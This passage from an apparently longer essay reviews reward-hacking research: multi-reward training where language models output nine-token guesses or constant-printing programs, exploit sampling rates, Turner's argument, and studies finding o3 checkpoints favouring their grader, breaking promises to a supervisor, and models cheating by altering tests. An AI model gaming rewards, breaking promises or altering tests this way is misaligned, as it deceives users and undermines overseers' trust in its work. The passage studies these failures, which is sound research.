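These doubts apply less to the programming experiments. Li and colleagues took problems from DeepCoder, a set of programming tasks, and added a test with a large input to each. They kept the problems whose human-written solution took at least 10 milliseconds on that input. The speed reward was 1 for any program that finished its slowest test in under 60 milliseconds of processor time, even if its output was wrong.

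| Reward used in training | pass@4, 1.7B model | Average running time | pass@4, 4B model | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.176 | 137 ms | 0.459 | 383 ms |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms | 0.593 | 486 ms |
| Correctness and speed, equal weights | 0.096 | 12 ms | 0.350 | 63 ms |
| Speed credited only when correct | 0.355 | 307 ms | 0.595 | 434 ms |

Here, training on the summed reward made both models worse at programming. In one example, the smaller model wrote a program that ran fast because it printed a constant without reading the input. On a similar problem, the model trained on the gated reward sped up a correct solution by replacing a quadratic-time loop with a single pass through the data.

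Even with gating, about 39 per cent of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses under the brevity reward were short and wrong, while 16 per cent were short and correct. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25 and 28 per cent as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31 per cent when the model was trained on correctness alone.

### Is this an interaction, or just bad weights?

An obvious objection is that nobody should weight brevity equally with correctness. In the worked case, shifting the weights slightly, to 0.55 for correctness and 0.45 for brevity, gives the careful solution an average of about 0.55 and the guess about 0.51, so training would select the careful solution. If the developers did value the two equally, the guess would be the better strategy by their own standards, and choosing it wouldn't be hacking. On this view, the theorem applies to developers whose chosen weights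 don't match their actual priorities.

That is a fair description of a single prompt. But the right weights depend on how hard the prompt is, and one reward normally has to cover thousands of prompts. A plain policy gradient favors the careful solution only if the weight on brevity is less than ρ times the weight on correctness, where ρ is the probability that careful work solves the problem. The weight on correctness must therefore be more than about 1.1 times the weight on brevity when ρ = 0.9, 3.3 times when ρ = 0.3, and 100 times when ρ = 0.01.

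GRPO makes small weights even less reliable, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose eight responses to a hard problem are all wrong and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the two short responses score 0.1, the others score 0, and GRPO gives the short ones an advantage of +1.73. The advantage is the same with a weight of 0.001, so the size of the weight makes no difference on problems the model cannot yet solve. In calculations by Li and colleagues with ρ at 0.2 or below, the guess prevailed at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the weight on correctness, even when the policy began with 85 per cent careful solutions.

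Their model treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. If it learns to guess on the hardest problems, it could presumably start guessing on problems it would otherwise have solved.

The training runs suggest the same thing. The mathematics table shows that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did not protect the 4-billion-parameter model from the brevity reward. Li and colleagues also tried an auxiliary reward for giving a negative number as the final answer. With this reward, the smaller model came to give almost only negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed this. The larger model kept nearly all its accuracy at a weight of 0.1, with a pass@4 of 0.616. A weight that is safe for one model can therefore ruin another, and the larger model's safe weight for one auxiliary reward did not protect it from a different one.

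Blaming bad weights is accurate but doesn't help much in fixing the problem, because how good a weight is depends on the task, the model and how the training method rescales rewards. Developers would have to keep retuning the weights as the mix of tasks changed. This is entanglement in Sculley and colleagues' sense, except that adding a component to a reward changes the training target. Adding an input to a model that predicts house prices changes how the model reaches its predictions, but the target is still the price.

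### How much of this is about combining sound components?

Two of the auxiliary rewards are bad by design, so the harm they do doesn't show whether sound components can be exploited in combination. The reward for negative answers copies a known kind of grading flaw, and only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer. Another reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the test set could do. The evidence on sound components comes from the other rewards, for brevity and speed. Li and colleagues constructed these too, as simple yes-or-no thresholds, and a graded reward for brevity might behave differently.

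Even brevity is sound only in a limited sense. It measures length exactly, and developers do want shorter answers, but not regardless of content. A copy of the model trained on an auxiliary reward alone can end up at nine tokens per answer, the same length as under the summed reward. So the exploit already existed in the brevity component, and the combination failed because correctness, at equal weight, did not prevent it. None of the experiments combines two components that are each safe to optimize alone. Whether such a pair can become exploitable when added together remains an open question.

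The definition of multi-reward hacking also depends on which policies one compares. If every conceivable policy counts, the best one under the summed reward is excellent, because it gives only the right number and earns full marks for both correctness and brevity. But this model can't find the right number without writing out the steps. The summed reward fails relative to what this model can do, and a model that could solve the problems without written steps would gain nothing by guessing.

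The theorem doesn't explain every failure either. Li and colleagues tested an AND rule, which rewards an answer only if it is both correct and brief. Brevity alone gets no reward under this rule, so the theorem doesn't apply. The 4-billion-parameter model still collapsed to nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.219. About 20.5 per cent of its responses were correct and brief, compared with 33.2 per cent for the model trained on the gated reward, so training on the AND rule did worse even by that rule's own standard. A likely reason is that the rule gives no reward for a correct long answer, so lucky short guesses are among the few things it can reinforce early on. The gated reward avoids this by giving long correct answers half credit.

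Another of their methods automatically adjusts the weight on brevity to make at least half of the responses short. Once more than half are short, the weight falls to zero within about 20 steps and training continues on correctness alone. The Qwen models still finished at nine tokens per answer. By then they were probably writing so few careful solutions that training had almost none to reinforce.

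Results for other models are more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 128 tokens for a "short" answer, didn't collapse under the summed reward. It learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 55 and 62 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for training on correctness alone and 63 per cent for the gated reward. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model with a limit of 512 tokens, finished at 58 per cent instead of 71. With the reward for negative answers, it did about as well as with correctness-only training for most of the run, then dropped to 4 per cent.

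### A search agent with a five-part reward

Verma's search agent, described earlier, is a useful comparison because he was trying to build a good agent, not to demonstrate a failure. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that by step 1,000 the agent's answers had a grounding score of about 88 per cent and it was making about one search per question. By these measures it was careful and economical, but it was answering fewer questions correctly than it had at step 500.

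Verma argues that the form of the reward is the problem and that adjusting the weights would only move the exploit elsewhere. As in the theorem, the agent could earn points for good habits more reliably than points for correct answers. His evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than his evidence for the decline. The correctness component was an F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference, but the test required an exact match. Part of the gap between reward and accuracy could come from that difference. He also dates the split between them to step 1,302 in his text but to step 1,000 in his timeline, where the output collapses at step 1,302.

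His repair resembles the one that Li and colleagues proposed:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonuses − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The multiplier on the bonuses and penalties is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma preferred this to an on-off switch because it still gives a nearly right answer some credit for being well grounded. He reports that the hacking stopped.

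The formula also cancels the penalties when an answer is wrong, a drawback his explanation doesn't mention. An agent that is going to fail anyway therefore loses no reward by making 20 pointless searches. If the penalties on a perfect answer exceeded the bonuses by more than about 1.37, the answer would score below zero and a wrong answer would score higher. Anyone using such a gate needs to keep the penalties small.

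### When extra components help

The same book has evidence for using several components. Verma found that training collapsed when the reward was F1 alone but not when it had several parts, and that without rewards for behaviour the agent made too many tool calls. He also explains that rewarding only correctness can teach an agent poorly, because one that answers from memory can be as accurate as one that looks things up, and so earn the same reward, although only the second will cope with questions about facts it never memorized. His runs suggest that extra components can prevent one failure while making another possible.

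*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) added penalties to a correctness reward for medical multiple-choice questions. Earlier work had found that models trained on such questions either stated the answer in the space meant for reasoning or put their reasoning outside that space. One penalty uses a model to measure how similar in meaning the reasoning is to a list of giveaway phrases, such as "the correct answer is". The other applies when a response has too many words before the reasoning begins. The paper reports better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy. But better formatting is close to what the penalties measure, and a model could presumably learn to reveal the answer in phrases unlike those on the list.

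In GRPO, a penalty can be equivalent to a bonus, so penalties aren't necessarily safer. Subtracting a point from every long answer gives each answer a score exactly one point lower than adding a point to every short answer would. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the two rewards produce identical training.

How the new component scores the outputs that exploit the old one matters more. Liang and colleagues trained image generators on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. The models learned to draw the objects and leave out the background. Adding a reward based on human preferences brought back richer scenes, presumably because people dislike empty pictures. A nine-token guess, by contrast, earns the maximum brevity reward, so that reward encourages the guessing that the correctness reward should discourage. When Li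 and colleagues added the reward for negative answers to those for correctness and brevity, the two Qwen models first became brief and then negative as well, and their accuracy fell below 2 per cent.

Liang and colleagues write that the second reward made the image generators' hacking milder and delayed it, but that shortcuts could still take over with long enough training, so they recommend stopping early. Here too, they judged the hacking by eye. Some of the delay may reflect slower training, since a model that has made less progress on a reward has had less opportunity to exploit it. They note that every method improves more slowly on any one reward when it has to optimize several. Their larger model reached a GenEval score of 0.98 when trained on GenEval alone, but 0.92 when trained on GenEval and two other rewards.

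## Are prediction pipelines as passive as the objection says?

The retailer's demand model fits the objection because its bad forecasts do not change the orders it later receives. Many other prediction systems affect their own data, which makes it hard to predict before release how a model will behave. Sculley and colleagues call this difficulty a form of "analysis debt".

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes bandit algorithms as the theoretically correct solution for direct feedback loops. These algorithms learn from rewards and try some actions partly to find out how well they work. Most teams still use ordinary supervised learning, and bandit algorithms may not scale to the huge number of possible actions in real products.

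"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" illustrates a hidden feedback loop with two investment companies, each with a model that predicts the stock market. If a bug makes one company's model sell, the price falls, and the other company's model reacts to the fall. The bug then affects a system whose engineers changed nothing. This contradicts the simplest version of the objection, in which debt causes problems only when a person edits the system.

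### A debt paper about learning from rewards

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, went further and applied the debt vocabulary to a system that learns from rewards. Their Decision Service, built at Microsoft, runs contextual bandits. A contextual bandit observes a context, such as a reader's location, chooses an action, such as which article to display, and receives a reward, such as a click. It learns nothing about the articles it didn't display. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such systems incur more technical debt than ordinary prediction, where the true label is enough to grade every possible answer. They list four sources of failure:

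- biased data, because the system sees rewards only for its own choices and some rewards arrive late
- faulty records, for example when an editor overrides the algorithm and the log keeps only the editor's choice
- changes in the environment, such as breaking news
- weak debugging, when engineers can't reproduce a run or ask how another policy would have done

The service deals with these in a four-step loop: explore, log, learn and deploy. It makes some choices at random and records the probability of each one. Suppose a site displays politics with probability 0.9 and sports with probability 0.1, and that 1,000 visits bring 45 clicks on politics and 10 on sports. To estimate the click rate if the site always displayed sports, the service divides the 10 clicks by 0.1 and then by 1,000, which gives 10 per cent. The same calculation for politics gives 5 per cent. The site can therefore compare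 policies it has never run, provided the log is correct. If the service recorded the sports probability as 0.05, the estimate for sports would double.

On one part of the MSN homepage, the service raised the click rate by more than 25 per cent over two weeks, compared with the editors' ordering. On another part, with ten times the traffic, the gain was 5.3 per cent. TrackRevenue, which optimizes the pages that advertisements lead to, earned 18 per cent more with the service than with a bandit that ignored context.

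Agarwal and colleagues then deliberately corrupted a day of MSN data and compared each policy's estimated performance in training with its performance on held-out data. With correct data, the two were within 5 per cent. Overriding a tenth of the recorded actions made them differ by a factor of 3, and including the chosen action among the inputs made them differ by a factor of 8.7. A policy trained on one day and not updated afterwards achieved 73 per cent of a fresh policy's click rate the next day and 46 per cent the day after.

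These results are good evidence that debt is a useful idea for the system around a reward. They are weaker evidence about flaws in the reward itself, because the service leaves the choice of reward to the customer. All the simulated faults make the system misjudge how many clicks it will get. If clicks are a poor stand-in for the site's goals, accurate estimates only help the system find clickbait sooner, and comparing training with held-out clicks won't reveal the problem. The paper mentions clickbait only as a timing problem, since fast clicks can temporarily bias the system. MSN's protection against a bad reward came from separately measuring visits per user and average visit length, which held steady or improved.

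### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system with no reward can change the world it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

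Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on an example z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ*)

The model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Their biased coin example works equally well with a school. Suppose half the pupils would have a 70 per cent chance of passing an exam and the other half a 30 per cent chance. The school gives more help to pupils its model predicts will pass. The real pass rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below. The results for the stronger half are as follows, and those for the weaker half mirror them.

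| Model | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest possible error | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was. The feedback widens the difference between the two groups of pupils from 40 points to only 50, where it stops.

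The model in the last row has a lower error than the stable one even though its predictions are wrong. Its exaggerated predictions push pupils' results further apart, which makes the results easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this model because each round treats the latest data as fixed and only tries to fit them. A method that also accounted for how its predictions affect the pupils would find it.

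Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. In their example of retraining that fails, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. In their simulation of credit scoring, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted their details slightly, and diverged when they adjusted them a lot.

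A similar condition applies to models trained partly on text or images from earlier models. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a proof that retraining converges if the amount of generated data is small enough.

Perdomo and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of performative prediction, since the choice of policy affects which situations and actions appear in the data. This supports the debt analogy, because it puts prediction pipelines and policy optimization in one mathematical family. The two still differ in whether training takes advantage of the model's influence, as the last two rows of the table show.

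### When training begins to use a model's influence

That difference can depend on a choice that looks like routine engineering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what happens when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn that behaviour, and hidden if it would not.

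In one of two small tests, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the honest prediction is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just above 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other's error entirely, reducing the total to about 1.25.

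In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The researchers set the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so they wanted it to defect.

Models trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a model at once and periodically replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often failed, even though the loss and the reward were the same. A copy that happened to make its own future easier scored better, so it replaced other copies.

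Methods other than population-based training can reveal the incentive. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the cooperation test in three of five runs without any added tuning, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher. Q-learning then credits the higher reward to the current choice.

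Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both readers' interests and which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, it changed readers more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how strong they are on a real site. But the results suggest that a team could turn a passive flaw into an active one by changing how it tunes a model.

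The proposed remedy was to rotate the models among copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender.

### Supervised training also searches

Supervised learning on a fixed dataset also searches for whatever scores well, so it is not entirely passive, even if the model has no influence on anything. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. A network trained to recognize cows may detect grass instead, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Another network learned to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combining this with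 the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible decision rules into nested groups: those that fit the training data, those that also work on new data from the same source, and the few that still work when the source changes, as the intended rule does. Training and ordinary testing can't separate a shortcut from the intended rule, because both score well. More data of the same kind rarely helps. The paper treats reward hacking as another form of this problem, and cites a program that paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing.

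Supervised training, then, is a search over functions, and it can find flaws that nobody noticed in the data, but it can't change how often those flaws matter. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs of cows show grass. A model that detects grass gets the other 50 wrong, and those 50 remain in the dataset and count as errors on every pass. In policy optimization, however, the policy produces more exploits as it learns them, and so fewer of the honest answers that could correct it.

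A shortcut learned by a prediction model can also carry over to a reinforcement learning policy. Reward models learn from fixed comparisons, and *DynaCF* (2026) notes that they often favour superficial features such as length and formatting. On its own, such a reward model only misjudges some answers, but training a policy against it can amplify the same shortcut into reward hacking.

### Three grades of activity

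The objection is therefore wrong to treat prediction pipelines as passive in general. A more careful version distinguishes three grades.

- **Coupling on fixed data.** Training may fit a flaw in the data, but the model's outputs do not affect later training data.
- **Unrewarded feedback.** The model's outputs affect later training data, but nothing in the objective favours outputs for having that effect.
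- **Reinforced feedback.** The model's own outputs determine where the flawed score is evaluated, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

| System | Do outputs affect later training data? | Does training favour high-scoring outputs? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier trained once on archived scans | No | No | Coupling on fixed data |
| School's exam predictor, retrained every year | Yes | No | Unrewarded feedback |
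| Contextual bandit that chooses news articles | Yes | Yes | Reinforced feedback |
| Language model trained with GRPO | Yes | Yes | Reinforced feedback |
| Recommender that predicts clicks and displays the top article | Yes | Only through the ranking | Unclear |

More data has opposite effects in the last two grades. It corrects errors in predicting a score, but no amount of it corrects errors in the score itself. If a bandit overestimates how many clicks an article will get, displaying the article corrects the estimate. But if an article does attract clicks and readers regret reading it, every display confirms its high score.

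Bandits and language models are in the same grade, but a language model has far more room to find exploits because it writes its own responses. The MSN bandit could choose only among the few dozen articles editors had selected, so it could favour clickbait only if an editor had let some in.

The grade can also depend on the flaw. A contextual bandit learns from the reward for each separate choice, so it reinforces clickbait directly. The bandit's effect on what readers will want next month is unrewarded feedback, unless something like population-based training selects for that effect.

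Recommenders are the hardest to classify. A model trained to predict clicks is not rewarded in training for causing them, which suggests unrewarded feedback. But the site displays the articles with the highest predictions, so the ranking favours clickbait even if the training does not. This resembles best-of-n sampling, with articles in place of responses.

People can also complete the feedback loop themselves. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) wrote that social media sites still relied largely on static models fed with users' viewing histories, although Google was moving towards reinforcement learning. They suggest that a company's strategic use of such models can amount to "human-driven RL". If a company tests two recommenders for a month and keeps whichever gets more viewing time, it is doing by hand roughly what population-based training does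 automatically. The company then selects for recommenders that benefit from any flaw in the viewing-time measure, though much more slowly than GRPO would.

The boundary is also unclear from the other side. Methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model can train on a fixed set of comparisons, which is coupling on fixed data by the definitions above. Yet their quality rises and falls much as it does in reinforcement learning, so a policy can overoptimize a flawed objective even when its own outputs never enter the training data.

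## In what sense does a policy search for exploits?

People who say that policy optimization "actively" searches for exploits may mean that the training algorithm samples outputs and reinforces those that score well. They may also mean that the trained model tends to pursue reward, even against the wishes of its users or developers, or that it reasons during a task about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. The objection that debt is passive depends only on the first meaning. Verma's search agent could have declined just as it did without representing its reward.

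The distinction still matters because the three kinds of search have different limits. Reinforcement can act only on outputs the policy already produces, but a model that reasons about its grader may find an exploit it has never tried.

### Training can't reinforce what it never samples

REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO, changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇J = average of R(y) × ∇log π(y), over responses y drawn from π

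Here J is the average reward, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. In practice, training estimates this average from a batch of sampled responses. A response outside the batch adds nothing to the estimate, however well it would have scored. Huang and colleagues note that if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a batch with no successes gives a gradient of zero.

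The effect is easiest to see in a policy that gives every response its own adjustable number, called a logit, and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(logit). In the simplified model that Li and colleagues use, one GRPO step changes a response's logit by

(α / n) × the sum of the advantages of that response's copies in the group

where α is the step size and n is the number of responses in the group. If an exploit does not appear in the group, the sum is empty and its logit stays the same.

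For plain REINFORCE, the average push on a response over all possible batches is π(y) × (R(y) − J), so it is proportional to the probability that the response already has. An exploit that makes up a tenth of responses gets 100,000 times the push of an equally high-scoring one that makes up a millionth.

The number of samples n that gives an even chance of meeting an exploit satisfies 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1/2, so n ≈ 0.693/p. The last column below assumes that training samples 256 responses at each step.

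| Exploit's probability | Samples for an even chance | Samples for a 95% chance | Steps for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 271 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 3 million | 2,708 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 3 billion | 2.7 million |

A long run could therefore find a one-in-a-million exploit but would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion one. These figures apply if every prompt offers the same opportunity for the exploit. If only one prompt in a hundred offers it, the policy needs a hundred times as many samples.

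A reward flaw does no harm if the policy never samples it, much like Fowler's stable module, but one chance sample can be enough for training to start reinforcing the exploit.

### How rare were the exploits in practice?

Li and colleagues write that the exploits in their experiments had a "very small probability" under the starting model, which almost never gives the same hard-coded answer to every problem. But the individual outputs were less rare than this suggests. The two Qwen models initially gave negative answers 0.5 and 0.7 per cent of the time, and reached nearly 100 per cent when trained on the summed reward. At 0.5 per cent, 139 samples give an even chance of at least one negative answer. Before training, 30 per cent of the larger model's programs and 64 per cent of the smaller one's already finished within 3 milliseconds, presumably because many of them crashed.

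Only the fixed habit of answering every question this way was rare at the start, and training could build it by reinforcing one ordinary-looking output after another. These experiments therefore show how far training can spread an exploit that is easy to find, but they don't show training reaching an exploit that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

### What makes an exploit easier or harder to reach

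Huang and colleagues use response coverage to measure how easily a policy finds the best responses. For each prompt, they divide 1 by the probability of a highest-scoring response, which gives the expected number of samples needed to see one. They then average over prompts, and a lower average means the policy finds the best responses more easily. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the same number measures how readily the model cheats.

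The average wait for an exploit can be long even when most prompts are easy to exploit. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in ten on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth. The average wait across all the prompts is about 10,000 samples, although it is only ten on each of the first 99. A model that learns the exploit on those prompts could then use it on the hard one.

Training on several rewards can also help a policy find an exploit sooner. Suppose an exploit requires two unusual steps, each of which the policy takes one time in a thousand. If the policy is rewarded only for taking both, it needs about 693,000 samples for an even chance of finding the exploit. If one reward component rewards the first step alone, the policy needs 693 samples for an even chance of finding that step. Once training has made that step routine, it needs another 693 for an even chance of finding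 the second. Developers sometimes add reward components so that a policy can start learning before it can do a whole task, and this can also help it learn exploits.

Training can also make an exploit harder to reach, because the policy that produces the samples keeps changing. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the probability of the best response falls almost to zero before it recovers. The number of training steps needed in that case grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developers will accept. The same could happen to an exploit, or to the honest answer that developers hoped training would find.

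Çağatan and Zhao (2026) give evidence in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that the search is local. They adapted a set of small grid games in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. Training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The researchers argue that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a training term that favours varied output solved the problem.

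A local search can also get stuck on an exploit that earns less than honest play, even under the flawed reward. In Boat Race, a game in which the agent should complete laps of a circuit, GPT-5-mini, which Çağatan and Zhao had not trained on the game, kept stepping back and forth between two cells to collect the reward from one tile. It averaged 9.4 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1.

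### Turner's argument that reward is not a goal

Nothing so far requires a model to want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning agents generally won't come to want reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

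In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Recognizing trash and carrying it to the can lead to reward, so training strengthens those habits. The AI may later learn what the button does, but plans to press it have never earned a reward, so training has not strengthened them. Turner points out that theorems guaranteeing that an agent ends up with the reward-maximizing policy assume far more exploration than a real agent does.

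Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself, so selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness.

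This is a good argument against assuming that a trained model wants reward, but it doesn't weaken the objection to the debt analogy, because on Turner's account reward also strengthens exploits.

The main reply to Turner is that language models have already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The trash-collecting AI has no history of acting on thoughts about its button, but a pretrained model may write in its reasoning that the tests probably check only one case. If that leads to a higher score, Turner's account implies that training will strengthen such reasoning. He acknowledged that he had not analysed pretrained language models. He also suggested that a broad range of training tasks might favour thinking about reward, since it would help with all of them, while a habit of solving mazes helps only with mazes. But he noted that the same training selects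 equally strongly for models that simply do the tasks, so the question needs evidence to settle it.

### How researchers measured reward-seeking

Evidence of reward-seeking is hard to get because a grader usually rewards what users want, and in those cases a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that tries to help users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They counted a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changed with those beliefs.

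The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded, so a model could not copy the behaviour from them. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

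The researchers first tried documents about one authority at a time, which gave ambiguous results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. They therefore set the grader against another authority in the same set of documents, which might say that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. A second copy of the model read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was

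rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them

They did this for three harmless choices of coding style, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They also compared these other authorities with one another.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers suspect its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

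### What they found in OpenAI's o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. Preferences among the other authorities changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing facts from documents probably doesn't explain the growth, because it should have strengthened those other preferences too. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and much less certain on some others.

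In another test, this one of honesty, the models had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish their coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the opposite. The models broke their promises at the following rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
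|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it was given any of the documents, so they did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. Its behaviour changed sharply when it was told that its grader rewarded honesty, after which it kept most of its promises. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, which put it under pressure to falsify records.

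A similar tendency appeared in two models that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the training taught something broader than those cheats.

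Reward hacking doesn't always involve reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might learn to skip difficult tests without ever reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

### How much the measurements prove

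The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no reward-seeking, it could be only because the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Differences in how believable the documents were could favour one authority over another, though this matters less when comparing checkpoints, which were trained on the same documents.

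The study doesn't refute Turner either. It doesn't distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose. His test also requires a choice between getting the reward and completing the task. In the promise experiment, breaking the promise achieved both, and a program can work with either kind of quotation mark, so neither case required that choice.

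One transcript comes closer to meeting his test. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, and a single answer can't show that the model reliably prefers reward to the task.

### When models reason about the grader

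The two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete guide to a model's actions. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. Anthropic reported that suppressing the internal representation of a grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, changed that model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence because it suggests the representation affected what the model did.

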